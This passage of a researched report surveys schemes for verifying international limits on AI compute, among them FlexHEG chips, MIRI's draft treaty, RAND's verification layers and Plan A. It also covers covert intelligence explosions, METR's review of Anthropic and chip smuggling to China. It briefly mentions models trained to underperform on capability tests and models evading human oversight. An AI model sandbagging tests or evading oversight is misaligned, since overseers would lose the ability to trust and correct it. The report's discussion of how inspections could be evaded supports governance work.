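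Rival governments would have to trust the unit, so Petrie and colleagues want its design to be open for anyone to inspect. If two blocs still could not agree on a design, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different outputs. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, the chance of missing all of 1,000 compromised devices would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 5,000 compromised devices, it would be less than 1%.

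The guarantee processor could not detect what happens after the computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI system that searches software for security flaws, where the chip cannot determine whether its owner means to repair the flaws or exploit them. A developer might also train a model to do badly on a capability test. Petrie and colleagues consider this very difficult to rule out while keeping the model private.

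Governments could use FlexHEG only to verify compliance, or have it enforce the rules as well. With verification alone, a state could still break the limit, but the others would be more likely to find out. With enforcement, the chips would block forbidden work, and any change to the rules would need the signatures of several key states. Even a powerful state could not then easily abandon the agreement alone, although it could leave gradually by making chips without FlexHEG.

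Petrie and colleagues also answer sceptics who expect cheating to undo any such agreement. In their simple model, the agreement is stable if early detection keeps a cheat's chance of winning the race at or below 75%, uncoordinated development carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and victory is worth no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. If the existing balance is worth 1 and losing is worth nothing, a cheat at those limits can expect 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1, the same as if it had complied. Deterring a government that valued victory more would take a greater risk of detection or catastrophe.

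### Export control, treaties and hard caps

Advocates of hardware controls agree on much of the engineering but want the controls for different purposes. CNAS puts export control first and sees international agreements as a later use. It argues that the present export controls are both too broad and too easy to evade. Because officials cannot see where chips go, they restrict whole countries, which costs American companies sales and encourages foreign customers to find other suppliers. Chips that could prove their location, or whose licences could be revoked, would allow narrower rules. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to promise chipmakers that new restrictions would not apply to hardware with approved security features.

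O'Gara and colleagues offer tools that governments could adopt for export control or treaties as the risks become clearer. They reserve the harsher ones, such as licences and caps on cluster size, for when the danger warrants them or the user is less trusted. They also suggest that reliable location checks might spare third countries from new export controls, since the United States would know whether chips sold there had been moved to China.

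Petrie and colleagues are mainly interested in treaties. They want chips to verify compliance, since rival powers would struggle to agree on a neutral inspector, and they see export controls as an early source of demand that could pay for the technology.

Aguirre wants hard caps on compute to prevent superintelligence altogether. His proposal would limit the total computation behind any AI model's output to 10²⁷ FLOP, which 100,000 H100s would take nearly ten months to perform. It would also limit a model's running speed to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the peak output of those 100,000 chips. He includes the speed limit because developers can make a finished model more capable by giving it more compute to run on. Developers would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, at first with good-faith estimates and eventually with cryptographically attested totals.

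To enforce the caps, Aguirre would combine location checks, lists of which other chips each chip may connect to, and small allowances of computation that a "governor" has to keep renewing. The United States and China would first have to decide, each for its own reasons, not to build superintelligence, and then agree on limits with other countries. He accepts that the caps may have to be lowered as algorithms improve. He also believes that existing chips have the hardware for a first version, but *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates hardware-enabled monitoring as low in technological readiness.

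These aims can conflict, because a switch that suits export control may make a treaty unacceptable to other countries. The United States might like to be able to disable any American chip that turns up in China, but China would be very unlikely to agree to run its economy on chips that Washington could turn off. Ansari expects many states to reject such concentrated power. Aguirre suggests that permission could require signatures from several governors, so that no single government would control the supply of licences.

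*AI 2040* would instead let each rival halt the other's chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that chips in data centres would eventually carry cryptographic software allowing either the United States or China to halt them at any time. This is meant to make progress reversible. If the agreement broke down, each side could destroy the computing power the other had added since signing it, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. An expiring licence is more useful for chips at a hidden site, since it takes effect without anyone having to find or contact them.

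Critics of the plan call this kind of control a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten replies that it resembles the rules for addictive medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections while most people notice nothing. CNAS takes the risk of abuse more seriously, citing the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in back door that let officials read private data. CNAS prefers designs in which the user knows what the chip reports. Petrie and colleagues argue that units built only to verify would give governments no new power to coerce anyone. But with such units, a chip in a covert project would keep working after it reported the breach, and other governments would have to stop the project themselves.

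## The view that a secret project would stay small and be found

Built-in controls would not cover the chips already in use, so other researchers would start with measures that governments could take sooner, such as registering chips, sending inspectors and protecting whistleblowers. They admit that each measure has gaps, but argue that a covert project would have to evade them all at once. To do that, it would have to use few chips and involve few people, and both limits would slow it down.

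Several weak checks can add up to a fairly strong one. Suppose a government had six unrelated ways to look for cheating, each with a 30% chance of exposing a project. The project's chance of escaping all six would be 0.7⁶, or about 12%. This calculation assumes the checks are unrelated. If three of them relied on somebody inside the project talking, a small and loyal staff might defeat all three together. Counting those three as a single check doubles the project's chance of escape to about 24%.

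### A treaty with a limit of 16 chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes the strictest version of this approach in its draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

Any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would count as a "covered chip cluster". (The current text also counts the chips' memory.) Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Governments would have to register every covered cluster and make sure it was at a declared site, where inspectors could monitor it. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

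The draft also limits training. Developers could train with up to 10²² FLOP without approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to disclose their code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that already existed when the treaty took effect. Many of these models are already public, and MIRI accepts that nobody can stop people from using them, but it hopes to prevent large modifications.

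The ban would begin at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in several American state laws. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's limit. MIRI chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will make future models more capable with the same amount of training.

The limits on chips and on training are meant to work together. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Both figures assume low-precision arithmetic, and the more usual 16-bit kind would take about twice as long. Someone who stayed just below the chip limit could run small experiments freely, but a banned training run would be very slow.

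MIRI wants governments to deal with the largest clusters first, because they could finish a banned run soonest. Its timetable closely follows how quickly clusters of each size could finish one.

| Cluster size (H100e) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registering all larger clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

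If governments met these targets, they would reach a cluster of exactly 100 chips shortly before it could finish a banned run that began when the treaty took effect. But a cluster of 90 chips could finish such a run in about 130 days and remain unregistered for two years. The treaty's text is stricter than the timetable, giving governments 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster. MIRI evidently doubts that they would manage this for the smallest ones.

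Registration would be of little use if owners could move their chips unnoticed, so governments would have to give 14 days' notice of any transfer and wait for approval. They would also update their registers at least every 90 days. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

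Better training methods could undermine all these numbers, so the draft would also restrict research. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The draft would restrict work on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training outside monitored sites and on more efficient AI chips. It would exempt research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, so inspectors who found an unfamiliar method in one of these runs would have evidence of forbidden research.

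A Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the thresholds. An Executive Council would sit above it, at first made up of the United States and China, each with a veto. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments, which would still rely on their own intelligence services as well.

A government that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit by inspectors. The country concerned would have to let them in within 24 hours of the Council's decision, up to 20 times a year. But the Council has to approve each inspection by consensus. As the draft stands, China and the United States, the two countries best placed to run a large covert project, could each veto an inspection on their own territory, though a veto would look suspicious.

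### Three tasks and six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper published in July 2025 by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, explains how different checks could support each other. Inspectors have to confirm that compute is being used as declared and that those uses are permitted. They also have to account for all the compute at declared sites and establish that nobody has a large undeclared cluster.

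A cheat needs to defeat the inspectors at only one of these tasks and will choose the easiest. If they would catch 90% of false declarations but only half of all hidden clusters, a sensible cheat would build a hidden cluster, and the chance of catching it would be 50%. Making the checks at declared sites even better would not help. The paper therefore looks for several independent ways to perform each task, which it calls layers:

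- security features inside the AI chips, such as attestation
- network taps, which are separate devices that copy some of the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Each layer could in principle cover all three tasks on its own, though with different weaknesses. Chip features would give the most detailed view, but inspectors would have to trust hardware that a rival might have designed or made. Governments could add taps and sensors designed purely for security to existing chips. But these devices observe a chip only from outside, so inspectors would have to infer what it was doing.

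The three layers that rely on people need little new technology, and governments could introduce them quickly. They would also protect the technical layers, because a state would need technicians to tamper with sensors or alter a chip design, and any of them might talk. Large AI projects have employed many people who could talk. Baker and colleagues counted 1,254 named contributors to Google's Gemini and 529 to Meta's Llama 3.

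### Checking a declared site

Suppose a declared data centre has 10,000 H100s, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the operator logs which jobs use them. If a tenth of those hours are unexplained, those 720,000 chip-hours would be enough for a training run of about 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed. MIRI's treaty would ban a run of that size.

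If the operator leaves a secret job out of the log, some chips logged as idle will have used power and exchanged data, which sensors and network taps can record. The operator might instead hide the job by exaggerating how long the declared jobs took. To test for this, inspectors can repeat parts of the declared work on computers they trust. If the work takes far fewer chip-hours than the operator logged, the operator has to explain what the chips did with the rest of the time.

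Re-running can also show whether the declared job took place at all. The operator saves copies of a model at intervals during training, along with the data and code used. Inspectors start from one saved copy, repeat the next stretch of training and check whether the result approximately matches the next copy. Someone might fake a series of copies without doing the training, so Baker and colleagues would add tests to detect such fakes.

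Inspectors would need to repeat only a small sample. If one stretch in a hundred were false, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one false stretch. The operator would have to commit to the records before learning which ones the inspectors would choose, because otherwise it could prepare honest records for those alone.

Companies will not want a rival country's inspectors to copy their models. To prevent this, inspectors could do the re-running in a small data centre that both sides help to secure. The inspecting side would supply and operate the computers, and the inspected side would control what information left the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". A newer design, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, does not require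 chips that both sides trust. Network taps would record the evidence, and inspectors would check random samples of it on computers with no outside connection.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also combine monitoring devices with a jointly verified data centre. They deliberately made pessimistic technical and political assumptions but concluded that, with serious effort, governments could verify rules for AI work in data centres within a few years.

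The accounting will never be exact, because sensors give only estimates and the same calculation can produce slightly different results when repeated. Baker and colleagues think taps and sensors best suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of unexplained use. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a 1% error would be enough to hide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP each month. A low training limit therefore requires much more precise accounting than a high one, especially at the largest sites.

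Inspectors could rely less on logs if the networking between chips were limited. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests limits under which groups of perhaps 128 chips could be used to answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Inspectors could set up these limits at existing sites without seeing any code. If they still could not tell what a site was doing, MIRI's proposed treaty would require the operator to switch the chips off.

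### Following chips from the factory

Logs and sensors cannot help with a site that nobody has declared. Governments could search for suspicious buildings, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats tracking the chips as more promising. Advances in distributed training may allow a covert project to split its chips among many modest sites. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 5,500 American homes. According to a 2023 estimate, about 500 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so a 6-megawatt site would hardly stand out.

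Searching for buildings would also waste much of the inspectors' time, because more than 80% of the power data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI. Some data centres run classified government networks, and their owners would resist a visit. Inspectors who got inside would still have to look for AI chips.

Fewer than 20 factories are needed to produce AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips there and record an identifier for each one. They could then visit random samples to confirm the chips' location and owner, and witness each chip's destruction at the end of its life. A covert project that wanted 5,000 new chips would have to divert 5,000 that inspectors had already recorded. If inspectors noticed the shortage, they could start by investigating the last recorded owners, even without knowing where the chips had gone.

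To find older chips, MIRI's draft would have investigators collect several years of sales records from chipmakers and server companies and compare them with what owners declared. MIRI expects that even classified government programmes bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Smuggling makes the records less complete, and so does China's growing production of its own chips, which foreign investigators would find harder to trace.

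MIRI argues that older chips can't be ignored even if new ones soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. If 10,000 hidden chips are enough for a forbidden project, they will still be enough after the declared stock doubles. The share matters more if declared projects keep advancing.

### Plan A

Declared projects do keep advancing in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project. It is the most detailed scenario of this kind, with a year-by-year story and more than a dozen supplements on how the measures would work. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

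*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by one of the contributors, explains the central agreement. In the late 2020s the US government realises it cannot control AI development while racing China, and it proposes a joint system of regulation. China shares some of the American fears and, because it believes it is losing, prefers an enforced tie. The two governments still distrust each other, so they design the agreement to benefit each of them even if the other cheats as much as it can.

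The American and Chinese governments begin by taking joint control of the supply of new chips. Chipmakers may sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check that they comply. The governments also trace existing chips through customer records and move them to licensed data centres, called whitesites, though they miss an estimated 1.5%. Each country's auditors can inspect the other's whitesites, using monitoring equipment that by the essay's estimate will take one or two years to develop.

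*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan in which each country regulates its own companies and the others can verify what those companies are doing, with no global regulator. It estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. More countries would join later in return for access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth they create.

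Under Plan A, companies continue to train models at the whitesites, but only up to a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising it at about the level of the most brilliant humans and use these systems to work on AI safety. MIRI's treaty would stop the advance well before AI could automate AI research. Both plans depend on knowing where the chips are, but Plan A also relies on the declared projects staying ahead of any hidden one.

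The scenario is designed to preserve that lead by slowing the discovery of better training methods and getting most of its progress from additional chips. A covert project could use a method leaked from a whitesite, but not the whitesite's chips. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let methods improve, which he thought might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases. That would leave everyone with fewer chips, including covert projects. But it would also reduce the declared projects' compute advantage, and any improved method that leaked would help a covert project catch up.

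### What the schemes leave uncovered

The schemes' designers do not expect them to work indefinitely. *Introducing Plan A* notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. It reports an estimate that, with its hidden chips, China would need more than a decade to build an AI that gave it a decisive advantage. It also concedes that once someone can train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's hardware, no agreement between distrustful governments can hold, because anyone could hide the few machines needed. Baker and colleagues likewise think that indefinite prevention is probably not viable, and that verification would mainly give countries time to prepare defences.

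MIRI says that clusters below 100 H100-equivalents may be quite difficult to find, and that a few researchers with ordinary computers could explore new approaches to AI without anyone noticing. RAND's six layers were not designed for such cases, because Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two months, four times MIRI's proposed limit, so a country could break that limit with a project too small for the RAND scheme to catch reliably.

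Much of the technology is also unfinished. Baker and colleagues warn that a determined state could probably get round the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress on them. Until then, governments would depend mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, which will become less effective if AI lets projects run with fewer people.

Capable AI creates another difficulty for MIRI's treaty, which lets people keep running existing models. MIRI justified this in 2025 by saying that those models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption becomes less safe as developers hand more of their research to AI. Inspectors would then have to determine what a model was working on as well as whether anyone was training a new one, and MIRI concedes that this might be impossible.

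Military work is the hardest to include. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to any detailed regulation of AI in mobile devices such as weapons, which may operate far from a data centre. MIRI proposes giving foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive military and intelligence data centres and relying more on automated checks there. This might persuade governments to sign, but inspectors would have the least access to the sites where a state could most easily hide a project.

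## The view that the danger lies inside known companies

Plans to count chips and search for buildings are mostly meant to find hidden sites. A leading AI company doesn't need a hidden site, because it already has the chips, staff and permission to operate. Some researchers therefore think the most likely secret project is undisclosed work at a company's known site.

Most such work is lawful today, unless the company withholds something it has a legal duty to report. Under a future treaty or a ban on superintelligence, the same research could become a covert project even if all the chips stayed where they are.

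### A secret intelligence explosion

The main worry is an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster. A company would use its newest model to write code, design experiments and choose which to run. If this produced a model that was better at research, the next round would take less time. The acceleration would continue only if each new model sped up the work by more than the remaining problems slowed it down.

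The public might not notice, because it sees only the models that companies release. Suppose a company releases its best model every six months. At the normal pace of research, its in-house model is never more than six months ahead of the public one. If research went ten times faster and the release schedule stayed the same, the gap just before each release would equal five years of progress at the normal pace.

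A company would have several reasons to keep this quiet. Competitors who heard of it might work harder to catch up, and foreign spies would try harder to steal the model. A frightened public might demand a halt, or the government might take the company over. The government might also want secrecy, for military reasons. Companies now publicise their best models to attract customers, but a company that earned more by using its newest model for research would have less need to publicise it.

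Big secret projects usually involve many people who might talk. AI systems doing research would have fewer chances than human staff to pass information to outsiders, and if a few scientists could direct thousands of these systems, few people would need to know the whole story. The company would not need conspicuous new buildings, because it would already have built most of its data centres openly. From outside, chips that run AI research look much like chips that answer customers' questions. An analyst might suspect something if a company had far more compute than its customers could be using. But to show this, the analyst would need to know how many questions the company answers and how much compute each answer takes.

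Funding might be harder to arrange. Guesses at the cost of an intelligence explosion range from $70 million to $2 trillion, so the cost is very uncertain. If it cost tens of billions, the company would probably need outside investors, who like to see growing numbers of users. The company could satisfy investors by continuing to sell weaker models, but it might also need customers to try its best models in order to improve those models. Secrecy would also achieve less if foreign intelligence services were likely to find out anyway. One proponent who set out the argument at length considers a secret intelligence explosion somewhat unlikely, though plausible enough to worry about.

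One reader also thought the argument relied on a sudden jump in ability, when steady acceleration was more likely. The proponent replied that progress could be steady inside the company and still look sudden from outside if releases did not keep pace. The reader also expected competition to limit the value of a secret lead, because cheap models already do much of the work of expensive ones and a more intelligent model is not always much more useful.

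The reader added that if only one or two companies could attempt an intelligence explosion, governments would know which companies to police. That would be easier than searching for an unknown site. But governments would still need to know what was happening inside those companies, and at present they depend largely on what the companies tell them.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment between August and October. It held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work.

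METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). If so, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one.

The figure of two is uncertain. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. That is well short of an intelligence explosion, although researchers at the company told METR they saw early signs that such contributions might come soon.

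Much of the evidence for the acceleration comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with a model called Mythos. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) The Institute for Progress notes that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Those who worry about secrecy would expect unreleased models to show more acceleration than public ones, but differences between the benchmarks might also explain part of the gap.

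Readers of METR's findings have to take a good deal on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the acceleration. An outsider would most want these facts when judging whether an intelligence explosion was near.

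Anthropic had the right to make these redactions and a serious reason for them, since publishing the details could help competitors go faster. But the arrangement left the company in control of the inquiry. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable. METR had reached no conclusion on this. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

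Anthropic's earlier risk report, from August 2026, shows how much a public version can leave out. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the speedup at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below twofold, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

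The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company crosses it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

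Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. She concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met it, based on the progress it expected rather than on what it had observed from current models. Crossing the threshold is not illegal, and no authority has found that Anthropic's August report broke the law. But a company preparing to sell shares has to describe its prospects and risks to investors, so financial regulation may reveal facts that AI regulation does not.

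Outside review did at least give the public a second opinion. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. METR could hardly have made these criticisms without access to the company, and most developers have not allowed a comparable inquiry into their research.

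Legislators have had trouble getting answers too. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, members of Congress complained that Anthropic was unwilling to provide information they had requested about incidents involving its models, and contrasted this with OpenAI, which had published a full technical report on its own incident in August. The letter is a complaint, not an official finding, and a company may decline such a request. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the unredacted METR report, and Anthropic could not refuse a subpoena as easily.

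The White House may know more than Congress, but Hashim complains in *A secret AI framework won't work* that the White House has kept even its rules for AI companies secret. A group of Democratic senators has demanded to see them, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has filed freedom of information requests.

### What companies must disclose about in-house models

California's SB 53 comes closest to dealing with the problem. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials may learn things that the public does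 not. Developers do not have to publish the more detailed report on a new model until they make the model available to others.

New York's RAISE Act will also require companies to publish frameworks that cover their internal models. But the Institute for Progress finds that neither state law requires any disclosure specific to automated AI research. A company need not publish how much of its research is done by AI, or how far its internal models are ahead of the ones it sells. The institute adds that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in at Hugging Face.

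The EU's AI Act is harder to apply to such models because it mainly regulates what companies place on the European market. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, and providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents. The Act's preamble exempts a model that its provider uses only for internal processes, if these affect nobody's rights and are not essential to a product or service for others, but it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. It also leaves out models that a company uses purely for research and development before putting them on the market. A company that kept a powerful model for its own AI research could therefore argue that the duties did not yet apply to it. Regulators might disagree, but they could challenge the company only if they knew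 the model existed.

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would narrow these gaps. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover in-house models that had shown, without prompting, that they could greatly speed up AI research. Concealing such a model might be legal today, but it would be illegal under this bill.

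The Institute for Progress wants legal duties to cover risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how models should behave. It hopes companies will voluntarily share data on how much AI contributes to their research. Keeping this voluntary would spare companies from having to reveal trade secrets, but a company trying to hide an intelligence explosion would be the least likely to share the data.

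### Permitted chips and forbidden methods

Known companies could remain a danger even under a treaty with inspectors at every declared site. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought makes this objection to Plan A in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, which Forethought published in July 2026. He compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden structures to study and guide the flames. If the fire gets in, it will spread much faster than it would have before.

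In Davidson's reading, Plan A pauses software progress from about 2030 but lets the world's stock of compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion would be 25 (5²) times faster in 2033 than in 2030, and about 600 (5⁴) times faster in 2040. One that would have lasted a year in 2030 might last about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

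Banned methods also accumulate under the plan. Companies may study new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. Someone who broke the agreement could adopt all the banned methods at once. Over the years, more companies and countries would also acquire enough chips to try this.

By the same rule, a licensed company with a tenth of the world's declared chips would progress nearly four times as fast as a covert project with the 1.5% of existing chips that Plan A's governments fail to find. The company would also already have staff and data centres. It would have to evade the inspectors at its own sites, while the covert project would have to avoid being found at all.

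One reader objected that compute can't speed up everything. Extra chips won't shorten an experiment that needs a week to produce a result, and researchers may need that result before they can plan the next experiment. The effect on Davidson's figures would be large if, for example, a tenth of the work in a one-year explosion took a fixed amount of time and the rest sped up as he describes.

| Year the deal breaks down | Compute relative to 2030 | Speed-up from compute | Duration if everything speeds up | Duration if a tenth of the work cannot |
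|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | 15 days | 50 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | 14 hours | 37 days |

With even this small share of fixed work, the explosion could never take less than about 37 days, however many chips there were. Governments would have weeks to react instead of hours. AI researchers might find ways to avoid some of the slow steps, but they would probably need time to learn which ways worked. Even so, 37 days is short for arms control, and an inspection system that updated its records every 90 days could miss the whole event.

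Another reader doubted that today's kind of AI would start an intelligence explosion, because it learns new skills too slowly. But this reader thought the accumulated chips were the real danger, since human researchers might one day find a method that could exploit them.

Davidson raised this problem when commenting on a draft of Plan A. In response, Plan A would give each side the power to halt or destroy the other's chips if the agreement broke down, an arrangement Davidson calls Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. To make the threat real, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada.

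Davidson doubts that this would work quickly enough. If detection or retaliation took several days, the explosion might already be over, or the violator might have copied its new model to safety. He worries even more that governments would not carry out the threat. To stop the violator from rebuilding, they would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

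China would have a further reason to hesitate, because carrying out the threat would leave it relatively weaker in the race that followed. In the plan's projections for 2040, China has a little over half as much compute as the United States, and only a tenth as much in the older chips that each country keeps in storage, out of the other's reach. Reluctance to strike first makes nuclear deterrence reassuring, but here it would let the violator carry on. Davidson suggests that governments might eventually have to let highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval, which many people would find as alarming as the breach.

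Davidson would prefer to start with the reverse of Plan A, stopping the growth in chips and letting software improve slowly. That would leave much less unused compute for a violator to exploit. But he accepts that Plan A's approach has an important safety advantage, because large models that reason in readable text are probably easier to control than smaller, more efficient ones whose reasoning people can't read. Better software is also more likely than chips to leak to covert projects, though tighter security and methods that work only at large scale would reduce what those projects gained. He isn't sure which approach is safer, but he would start with software because governments could add chips later if they changed their minds, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built.

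## How much computing power could be hidden

A project outside the known companies would need chips that the authorities had lost track of. No treaty limits AI chips yet, so the closest evidence on hiding them comes from the smuggling of export-controlled American chips to China.

### Chips smuggled to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time and roughly a third of China's. The paper's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100e lawfully, through imports or from its own factories, so the smuggled share of its compute would be 19% at the low end of the range and 57% at the high end.

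A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the trade separately at each end. To estimate diversion, it added up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came from indictments and press investigations, and got nearly 300,000 H100e. It reduced this total because some allegations may be false or overstated and some of the chips may never have reached China. Then it scaled the result up to allow for unnoticed smuggling.

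The size of that last adjustment is largely a guess. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and reporters had found about 25% of the trade, within a range of 10% to 80% (the upper end is 60% in a note to the report). It drew on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%).

The diversion estimate is about 530,000 H100e. It assumes a detection rate of 25%, meaning that known cases account for a quarter of the chips smuggled into China, or roughly 130,000 H100e. If known cases were 80% of the trade, the total would be only about 160,000, and if they were 10%, it would be 1.3 million. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured for chips.

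Epoch AI estimated resale by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handled. Reporters for *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times* had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Following an earlier CNAS study, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers that year, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Seventy-five sellers with 1,600 chips each, typical values within those ranges, would handle 120,000 chips a year, and a few very large sellers could make the total much higher. Epoch AI also assumed that about 18% of smuggled chips went straight to their users, bypassing resellers. The resale estimate was about 700,000 H100e, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

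Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. It acknowledges that this averaging raises the median and narrows the range.

Others have reached similar figures. CNAS researchers estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. The analyst Aqib Zakaria built on their work and estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch AI also used part of the CNAS model for its resale estimate.

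### How the cases came to light

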